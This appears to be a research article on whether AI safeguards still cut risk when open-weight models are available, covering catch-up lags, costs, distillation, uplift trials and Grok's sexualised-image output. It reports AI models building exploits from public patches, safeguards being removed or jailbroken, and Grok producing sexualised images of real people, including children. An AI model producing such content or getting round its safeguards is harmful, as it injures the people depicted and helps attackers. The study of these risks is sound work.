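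Experts also write the test questions, often supplying the relevant details. An unskilled person has to work out what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the advice. A model that asks useful questions and admits uncertainty could help a beginner much more than one that invents a plausible procedure, even if both score the same on multiple-choice questions. Measuring this difference requires trials with people. Wallace and colleagues list the rate of invented answers among the factors their scores leave out.

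Ease of use also affects marginal risk. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller version runs on computers with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek R1 has nearly six times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss and needs much more hardware. Even where the two models scored about the same in biology, gpt-oss could add risk by giving that ability to people who were unable to run R1. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the larger gpt-oss was being downloaded more than three million times a month, but download counts don't measure how many of those people intended harm.

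A test of two models also cannot measure how many users blocked by one would switch to the other. A safeguard's value still depends on that number, even when the alternative is just as good.

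## How soon and at what cost the same capability appears elsewhere

A safeguard can prevent harm until an alternative model becomes available, and afterward among people who find the alternative too expensive or too difficult to use. A comparison of test scores leaves out both the timing and the expense, because it treats an alternative as either existing or not.

The catch-up lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. The simplest way to calculate it is:

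lag = release date of the open model − earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page, applies this formula to a general index of ability from the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. It took 3.4 months for level 51 to reach an open model, and level 60 could take more or less time than that.

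### Estimates of the lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that open models lagged behind closed models by an average of four months. It ranked models by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model so far and measured the time since the best closed model had last not been significantly better. Averaging over every day avoids understating the lag, which is shortest on the day an open model is released because that model stays the same while closed models improve.

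"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If the test instead requires the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in ability was 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

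Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores, and closed developers don't always release their best models. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be too high because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs an open model badly will lower the model's score.

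The main estimate for cyberattacks comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, while open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it was released. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

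AISI warns that nobody can infer the lag in other capabilities from its cyber results, so the company in the virus case can't use its lag figure. Open models might trail by much more in biology, or by less, depending on what their developers train them to do. AISI also says its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

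Two newer estimates cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI judged the model about four months behind the US frontier on a set of cyber benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer lag using Epoch AI's own cyber index. CAISI (2026) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and estimated a longer lag for its general ability than AISI later estimated for its cyber ability.

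| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
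| CAISI, reported by Kumari | September 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Two organisations tested the same model, GLM-5.3, within about a month of each other, and their estimates of its lag differed by two to three months. A difference of this size is unsurprising, since Epoch AI's general estimate moved by two months when only the statistical rule changed. But it is large compared with the lag itself, and a developer that wants to drop a safeguard could pick the shorter estimate. The estimates also don't establish a steady trend. AISI found the cyber lag narrowing, while Epoch AI's general lag was slightly longer in 2026 than before.

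### What a lag is worth

Suppose a safeguard averts one harmful success a month until an equally good open model appears. With a four-month lag, it averts four. This invented example assumes that the safeguard becomes useless on the day the open model arrives, which requires every blocked user to switch to it at once. If some never switch, or the open model is slightly worse, the safeguard keeps part of its effect. Over a full year the totals are:

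| Averted per month after the open model arrives | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 8.25 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 9.5 |

If an open model follows after a four-month lag and the safeguard then keeps half its effect, it averts as much harm in the next eight months as in the first four. In the earlier worked example, where 70% of blocked users switched to a slightly worse model, just under half the effect survived. An estimate that counts only the lag could therefore miss half of what the safeguard achieves in its first year.

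The lag measures how long open models take to reach a given level of ability, but a leading developer keeps releasing better models. If it releases one every three months and open models stay four months behind, no open model ever matches its newest one. The availability of comparable models might then justify relaxing the safeguards on last year's model, but not on the current one.

The example also counts a successful attack as averted when the safeguard only postpones it. A patient criminal can wait four months, download the open model and carry out the same attack, so the safeguard reduces the harm only if something else changes in the meantime.

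### Using the interval to prepare

In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval between the first sign of a worrying capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that the cost of reproducing a capability falls so quickly that permanently denying people access would require ever more intrusive controls, and that society should instead use the buffer to make itself harder to harm.

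A temporary safeguard can have a lasting effect if defenders use the lag to prepare, but if they do nothing, it provides only the delay. Suppose they repair half of the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited, and the success rate of attacks falls by half. Attacks with the open model then also fail more often, long after the lag has ended. This preparation lowers p_alt, the success rate with the alternative in the earlier formula, so a calculation that treats p_alt as fixed leaves out the benefit.

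How much a lag helps also depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can sometimes distribute a fix within a week, while developing a vaccine or expanding the screening of DNA orders can take much longer. A four-month lag may therefore help more against hacking than against biological attack.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic came close to Toner's proposal with Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview and let them look for vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also say that openly available models with similar abilities "have now arrived".

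AISLE's experiments with small open models cast some doubt on whether attackers lacked an equivalent for finding flaws. There is stronger evidence that they lacked one for a time for building complete attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports the results of an Anthropic test in which a model has to take full control of a program. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of tasks and GLM-5.3 in 4%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. On ExploitBench, the test based on the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview built 56 complete attacks in 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 built 50.

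That difference is 1.5 percentage points, and could be due to chance. A simple 95% interval runs from a three-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a six-point lead for Mythos Preview. The true interval is probably wider because the test repeats the same 41 vulnerabilities. An open model had therefore roughly caught up with Anthropic's April model four to five months later, but not with its successor, Mythos 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own scores on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Z.ai lengthened the four-to-five-month lag slightly by holding back the model's weights for two weeks while it completed safety checks.

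It is harder to tell what defenders achieved in those months. The figure of 10,000 counts vulnerabilities found, but finding one protects users only after the software's maintainers write a repair and users install it. The count doesn't show how many repairs reached users by August, or how many of the flaws attackers would have discovered themselves. The benefit also depends on how many serious flaws GLM-5.3 could find in the same software. Repairing 10,000 of them would remove most of the attackers' opportunities if there were 12,000, but only a tenth if there were 100,000.

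Some widely used software remained vulnerable. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws and found several in a browser. The model combined these into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The work took a day and required less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network devices. Project Glasswing's members may never have examined those programs, so these findings don't show that the project failed, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

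Security fixes can also help attackers. When the maintainers of an open-source program publish a fix, anyone can study it to work out what was wrong, and users remain exposed until they receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this "patch gap" with GLM-5.3 on Firefox. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only the information available on the release date. It produced a working attack on all six, for about $1,000 of computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

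To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model had to combine a published flaw with an undisclosed one, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, repaired on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser in the same way, but failed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall. They recommend shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering it, or keeping repairs private until they are ready to install.

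Institutions outside the software industry seem to have used the interval less well. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Initial access to Mythos Preview was also by invitation, so hospitals and other defenders who weren't invited had to rely on other tools. Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke in. A restricted release gives selected defenders a head start, but the others may not get a comparable tool until attackers do.

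### Hardware, hosts and prices

Running an equal open model privately can still be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, about 20 times the memory of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor. Compressing them to half a byte each would halve that. Renting one H200 costs $3.79 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Servers commonly hold eight, so a user would need two servers for the compressed model, at about $61 an hour, or three for the one-byte version, at about $91. A month of continuous use would cost roughly $44,000 or $66,000. These estimates cover memory for the parameters and leave little room for long tasks.

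Tom's Hardware expects GLM-5.3 to need one server with eight H200s. That hardware costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. Tom's Hardware concludes that expense may be the biggest obstacle for malicious users, but its calculation assumes that the server produces one stream of text at a time. A server that handles many requests at once can generate far more text for the same rent, which is how hosting companies can charge so little.

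Most users don't need their own server. They can pay a company that runs the open model and charges for each token. At advertised prices, AISI estimated the cost of one long simulated attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, as follows:

| Model | Weights | Cost of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

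These prices are not directly comparable with Tom's Hardware's $8,422, which is the price of 100 million newly written tokens. In a long attack, many of the tokens are earlier text that the model rereads, and companies charge much less for those. The models in the table also differ in ability, since DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the attack than Opus 4.5. On shorter tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

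Price therefore gives someone who can use a hosted model no reason to stay with the closed one. It may even attract offenders whom no safeguard has blocked. The remaining obstacles are preparation and expertise. Ament and colleagues spent about $1,000 on each attack on Firefox, after spending more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment. Part of that paid for careful research, some of which a criminal could skip, but they would still need to know what to build and how to recognise a working result.

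A company that hosts a downloadable model sees the requests, so it can also screen them, close accounts and keep records for the police. Someone who wants to avoid this has to pay for private hardware. In the Firefox experiment, however, none of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the researchers, including Z.ai, refused a request, and no request triggered a safeguard. If hosts did screen for such work, a model like Kimi K3 would be much harder for an ordinary offender to use, even though anyone could still download it.

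Private use tends to get easier over time. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, a capability may reach well-equipped groups and customers of hosting companies after four to seven months, and people with a good home computer some months later. Removing a model's refusals adds little delay for most users. Anthropic estimated that this costs $4,400 for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, but Kumari reports that several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

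An unskilled offender may depend on a hosting company that tolerates his requests or on someone who has packaged the model for home use. Assuming the same lag for all offenders therefore exaggerates how quickly a safeguard stops working against him.

### When the alternative depends on the developer's own release

A developer may itself affect when an open model arrives, and these estimates don't account for that. Distillation means training a model on the output of another, usually stronger model. A company that sells access to its model can therefore give competitors training data for the alternative it later cites.

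Suppose competitors would need twelve months to match a company's model on their own, but only four if they can train on its answers. In the fifth month, the company compares its model with a competitor's, finds them equal and proposes dropping its safeguards. The comparison is accurate, but if the company had not released its model, the competitor's would not have existed for another seven months. The marginal risk of the original release therefore included the harm people would do with the competitor's model in the eight months before competitors could have built one on their own. A test against the models on the market at the time of release would have missed that harm, because the competitor's model did not exist yet.

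The company can't undo its release, so the existing copy belongs in the baseline when the company decides whether to keep its safeguards. But that decision also affects what the next copy can do. If the company's filter withholds detailed advice on viruses, a competitor can't train on that advice. If the company removed the filter, a competitor could distill the advice into an open model, which might then help people who had never used the company's assistant.

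In 2026, Moonshot was accused of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable. The news site The Decoder, reporting on the British and American government tests of Kimi K3, raised distillation as a possible explanation for the model's wide lag in building cyberattacks. If a closed model answers general programming questions but declines to build attacks, a model trained on its answers could learn general programming much better than attack-building. A developer that spent less effort on hacking would produce the same pattern, so the test scores can't show whether Moonshot copied anything.

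The dates are also inconclusive. Fable 5 was on the market by 17 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A month is enough to collect Fable's answers for the last stages of training, but probably not to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from them. So even if the accusation is true, Fable probably explains only part of Kimi K3's ability, and Moonshot might have produced a somewhat weaker model at about the same time without it.

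Mythos Preview provides some evidence on how much distillation matters. Its restricted release gave competitors few chances to collect its answers, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched it within four to five months. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models, so the case doesn't show that the company caught up independently. But it suggests that withholding one model from the public won't necessarily delay competitors much beyond the usual lag.

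## Trials that measure what people gain from a model

Researchers measure uplift directly by running trials with people, because an open-weight model may help a novice much less than its high test scores suggest, even if it arrives within months and costs little to use.

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model, so that any difference in skill or motivation between the two groups is due to chance. Both groups attempt the same harmless proxy task, and the uplift is the difference between their results.

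The tools the comparison group may use set the trial's baseline. A trial measures uplift over a pre-AI baseline if that group has only search engines and textbooks, and over a post-AI baseline if it also has an open-weight model. A model could look very helpful in the first kind of trial and add almost nothing in the second.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 76 participants internet access alone. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. Participants received goals but no instructions,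 and had to work out which materials they needed.

The tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

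| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and model users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was larger, 80% against 62.5%, and was significant. But excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

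The trial doesn't show a large effect, but it can't exclude a moderate one. The 95% interval for the ratio on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Only nine people completed the sequence, and two more successes in the model group would have put that group ahead.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. They chose the trial's size by assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

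The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. A fivefold gain per task is therefore very unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but a 40% gain or even a doubling remains plausible. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis with the same result.

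Other results also suggest some benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached each one except the final step of assembling DNA. More of the model group might have finished with more time, but they might equally have got stuck at later steps where the models were less useful.

The participants' experience suggests why the models did not help more. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

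Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A person who is better at using AI might gain more, and newer models might make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, and never required them to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real offender would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete the whole project, with or without a model.

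The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers guarded against bias by registering their main measure in advance and having staff assess samples without knowing which group had produced them.

### Plans and computer-based tasks

Most earlier public trials, including one that the research organisation RAND published in 2024, tested planning or finding information. Anthropic ran a planning trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring biological weapons. The comparison group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting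 firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Grading each person's plan provides more information than recording only success or failure, so a small trial can detect a large effect, though it may miss a smaller one. Suppose that grades run from 0 to 100 and that people with the same tools typically differ from their group's average by 15 points. A trial with two groups of ten would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, but would usually miss a difference of 10 points.

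Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections as a precaution. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on important evaluations, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for them.

A good plan also doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that such evaluations arguably miss important physical obstacles, and that answering sceptics probably requires trials of physical work. It still considers Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the evidence made the danger plausible. The laboratory trial partly supports the sceptics, at least for the models of mid-2025.

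The gains were much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading models and others with the internet alone. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with the models, a little more than three times as high. The researchers describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer.

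On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them 5%, and expert virologists 22%. The novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on tests such as the virology one. The sample was also small, as just ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with models and without.

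In one long virology task, model users did no better than the others (53% against 58%). The researchers suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If much of a model's benefit comes from finding the right source, an alternative that searches well could provide much of that benefit, even if it reasons less well.

The models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. This makes it harder to infer the quality gap from tests of models. If novices can't use a better model's extra ability, its advantage over an open-weight alternative will be smaller for them than the scores imply. But the advantage could also be larger for novices, for example if the better model explains itself more clearly or needs less careful prompting.

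### What participants did about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly hindered dangerous uses of AI in biology.

That conclusion is too strong. The 89.6% comes from free-form notes that participants wrote after each task, not from a survey question about safeguards. The researchers used an AI system to look for signs of difficulty in the notes. The suggested topics for the notes didn't include refusals, so some participants may have encountered one without recording it. The AI system's coding may also be unreliable, because it found references to a model's refusal in the notes of 22% of participants in the comparison condition, who had no model.

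The participants were also answering test questions, and people ask many questions about laboratory work for legitimate reasons that a developer wants to allow. Anthropic says that its classifiers block a narrow range of information and that its main concern is long processes in which someone repeatedly consults the model. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model with those classifiers. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely stopped novices from getting help with questions like these, but weak evidence about how those safeguards handled explicit requests for help with a weapon.

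A safeguard that stops almost nobody has little value even if no other model exists. A company that removed it could truthfully report almost no increase in risk, but that would be because the safeguard was bad, not because other models were available. A better safeguard might be worth having.

Participants in both trials used several companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of the messages in the computer-based trial. In the laboratory trial, OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Participants evidently weren't strongly attached to one assistant, but these figures don't estimate the substitution share. The researchers had already provided the models and explained how to use them, which removed most of the friction of switching, and participants had no reason to fear a ban. The laboratory trial also blocked all other companies' models,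 so nobody there could choose an open-weight one.

### Why internet access is the wrong comparison

The comparison groups in all three trials had no AI model. The trials therefore measured how much a model helps people who would otherwise have no AI, but a developer deciding whether to drop a safeguard needs to know how much its model helps people who can already use another one.

The earlier formula for what a perfect safeguard averts per attempt makes the difference clear. Rearranged, it is:

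s × (p_own − p_alt) + (1 − s) × (p_own − p_none)

The first part covers people who switch to the alternative, and the second covers people who end up with no model. A trial that compares an unrestricted model with the internet estimates p_own − p_none, which appears only in the second part. In the earlier worked example, such a trial would measure an uplift of 0.8 percentage points, or eight successes per 1,000 attempts. The safeguard averted only 3.8 successes per 1,000 attempts, because 70% of blocked users switched to a model that was nearly as good.

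Existing trials therefore help estimate how much a safeguard achieves against people who won't switch to another model. They can also set an upper limit on the safeguard's effect. If the alternative is at least as helpful as no model, and leaving aside extra attempts and gains from combining models, a safeguard can't prevent more per attempt than the model's uplift over the internet. If a precise trial found almost no uplift, the safeguard would have little to prevent, whatever else was available. The laboratory trial suggests little uplift, but its estimate is far from precise.

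Formal risk models tend to use the same baseline. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with the risk from attackers who make negligible or no use of AI, then estimate how much AI adds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. To judge a safeguard, an assessor would instead have to subtract the harm expected with the models already available. Even the comparison with no AI would need better data, since Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical threshold.

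The trials of mid-2025 may also give a rough idea of how much today's alternatives help. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by a few months to a year in general ability. If the same is true in biology, which nobody has established, open-weight models had matched the closed models of mid-2025 by about mid-2026. The laboratory result would then be a rough, and probably low, estimate of p_alt − p_none today. Nobody yet knows how much a current closed model would add to that.

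### The missing trial

A trial could give everyone the same open-weight model, and also give one group the developer's model with its safeguards and another group that model without them. The difference between the two groups' results would measure what the safeguards prevent among people who already have the alternative.

Two further groups would help to explain the result. The following success rates are invented:

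| Tools, in addition to the internet | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Open-weight model | 9% |
| Open-weight model and safeguarded closed model | 9.5% |
| Open-weight model and unsafeguarded closed model | 11% |

Here the two unrestricted models together raise success by five percentage points over the internet alone. The open-weight model accounts for three of those points. The safeguarded model adds half a point, either because its permitted answers are useful or because some participants get around the safeguards. Removing the safeguards adds another 1.5 points, which is the figure the developer needs.

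Unlike a comparison of p_own with p_alt, which tests each model separately, this design would measure any benefit from combining the models. Participants could use the open-weight model for questions that the safeguarded closed model refuses and the closed model for everything else.

None of the three existing trials has produced this figure. OpenAI's tests compared gpt-oss with models that were already available, but involved no human users. Anthropic also published preliminary results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing safeguards. A trial like that can indicate how much help people can get despite the safeguards. This may be less than an unsafeguarded model would give, because Anthropic has found that some jailbreaks make a model considerably less capable.

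The proposed trial would still not measure the substitution share. The researchers would give everyone a working open-weight model, as if every blocked person knew about the alternative and could run it. The trial would probably underestimate the difference for the wider population, because some people never switch and so lose more when a safeguard blocks them.

Researchers could learn something about switching to other models by giving one group only the closed model with safeguards and the other only the same model without them, while letting both groups find and use any other model on their own. They could record how many people in the safeguarded group looked for an alternative, how long it took them and whether they got it working. But paid volunteers might give up sooner than a determined offender, though they might also experiment more freely because nobody would report them to the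 police.

The developer would have to cooperate in either version, since outsiders can't switch off a closed model's safeguards. Its staff could run the trial, but they would have an interest in finding no difference if the company wanted to drop the safeguard. Independent researchers could reduce that problem by using harmless proxy tasks, as in the laboratory trial, and registering their analysis in advance.

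### How many people it would take

Low success rates make such a trial very expensive because it needs many more participants. Suppose a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4. If half the comparison group succeeds, researchers need about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 5% succeed, they need about 2,200 per group.

The missing trial would need even more people, because giving everyone an open-weight model shrinks the difference between the groups. Researchers would need about 6,400 people in each of the two main groups to distinguish 9.5% from 11%, as in the invented example. If each person worked for 156 hours, as in the laboratory trial, the total would be about two million hours. At $28 an hour, the rate that Zhang and colleagues paid participants on written tasks, wages alone would cost about $56 million.

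With 75 people per group, about the size of the laboratory trial, researchers would detect that difference only about 6% of the time. They would miss even a doubling, from 9.5% to 19%, in about six trials out of ten. A developer could therefore run a trial of this size, find no significant difference and announce that its safeguard has no effect, when the safeguard was halving the success rate.

Researchers can get more information from fewer people by grading each attempt or counting the steps completed. They can also choose easier tasks, or have each person work on some problems with the model and others without it. They must then assume that partial progress, or success at something easier, predicts the chance of completing a dangerous project. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt this. The model group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step, but no more people finished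 all three core tasks in that group than in the other.

A more practical aim is to rule out a large effect. But even a tiny effect may justify keeping the safeguard when a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. For attacks that could cause a pandemic, no feasible trial could rule out every effect worth preventing, so the developer would have to combine the trial's results with estimates of how many people attempt such attacks and how many would switch models.

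## Which tools offenders use when alternatives exist

Records of real misuse are the most direct evidence of what offenders do when one model refuses them and another is available, because participants in a trial can use only the models researchers allow. The evidence is incomplete, and the findings differ by offence.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an editing feature to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), users could alter a photograph of a real person with a short request such as "put her in a bikini". "Nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, had already existed for years, as had open image models that people could adapt to depict a particular person. If the availability of alternatives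 makes a tool's contribution small, this feature should have changed little.

To estimate how much people used it, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between the launch and 8 January. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about three million in 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, equivalent to more than 23,000 in total, according to The New York Times (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's counts.

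With a sample this large, chance has little effect on the estimates. A simple 95% interval is three million plus or minus about 30,000 for all the images, and roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the images of children. A separate estimate by The New York Times was close to CCDH's. The newspaper analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, using one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. It estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, about 200,000 a day. CCDH's figure for women, as The Independent reports, was almost two million in 11 days, or about 180,000 a day.

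The definition of "sexualised" makes a bigger difference. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud found people in minimal clothing in 53% of 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. The researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85%, according to TechSpot. CCDH also did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. Some people edit pictures of themselves, and one user can make dozens of images of the same woman, so the estimate of three million images is not a count of victims.

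X restricted the feature in two steps, and both left gaps. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X limited image generation through Grok to paying users on 9 January, then announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for anyone. After the first step, paying users could still undress people in images, and the web version of Grok still produced such images for free, according to Futurism. After the second, the separate Grok app reportedly still produced them, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

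There is little evidence about what happened next. CCDH's sample ends on 8 January, so it can't measure the effect of either restriction. A brief online summary of the Times' reporting, *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), states that the increase slowed but did not stop once X began charging. If that is right, the modest fee may have discouraged some people even though the same company offered a free version elsewhere. There are other possible explanations, because several countries were investigating or blocking Grok by then, the novelty may have worn off, and paying also means handing over a card number. There seems to be no comparable count for the weeks after 14 January, and no measurement of how many users moved to nudify services.

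### Why older tools did not make Grok's contribution small

Even without that measurement, we can put an upper limit on how many of Grok's three million images people would otherwise have made with other tools. For that to be true of half of them, people would have had to make 1.5 million fewer images with other tools in 11 days. The New York Times reported that the burst surpassed the collections of deepfakes on other sites, which makes a drop that large hard to believe. However, this comparison leaves out images that people make with a nudify service and never publish. Many of Grok's images were also milder than a fake nude, so the count overstates how much harm Grok added relative to those services.

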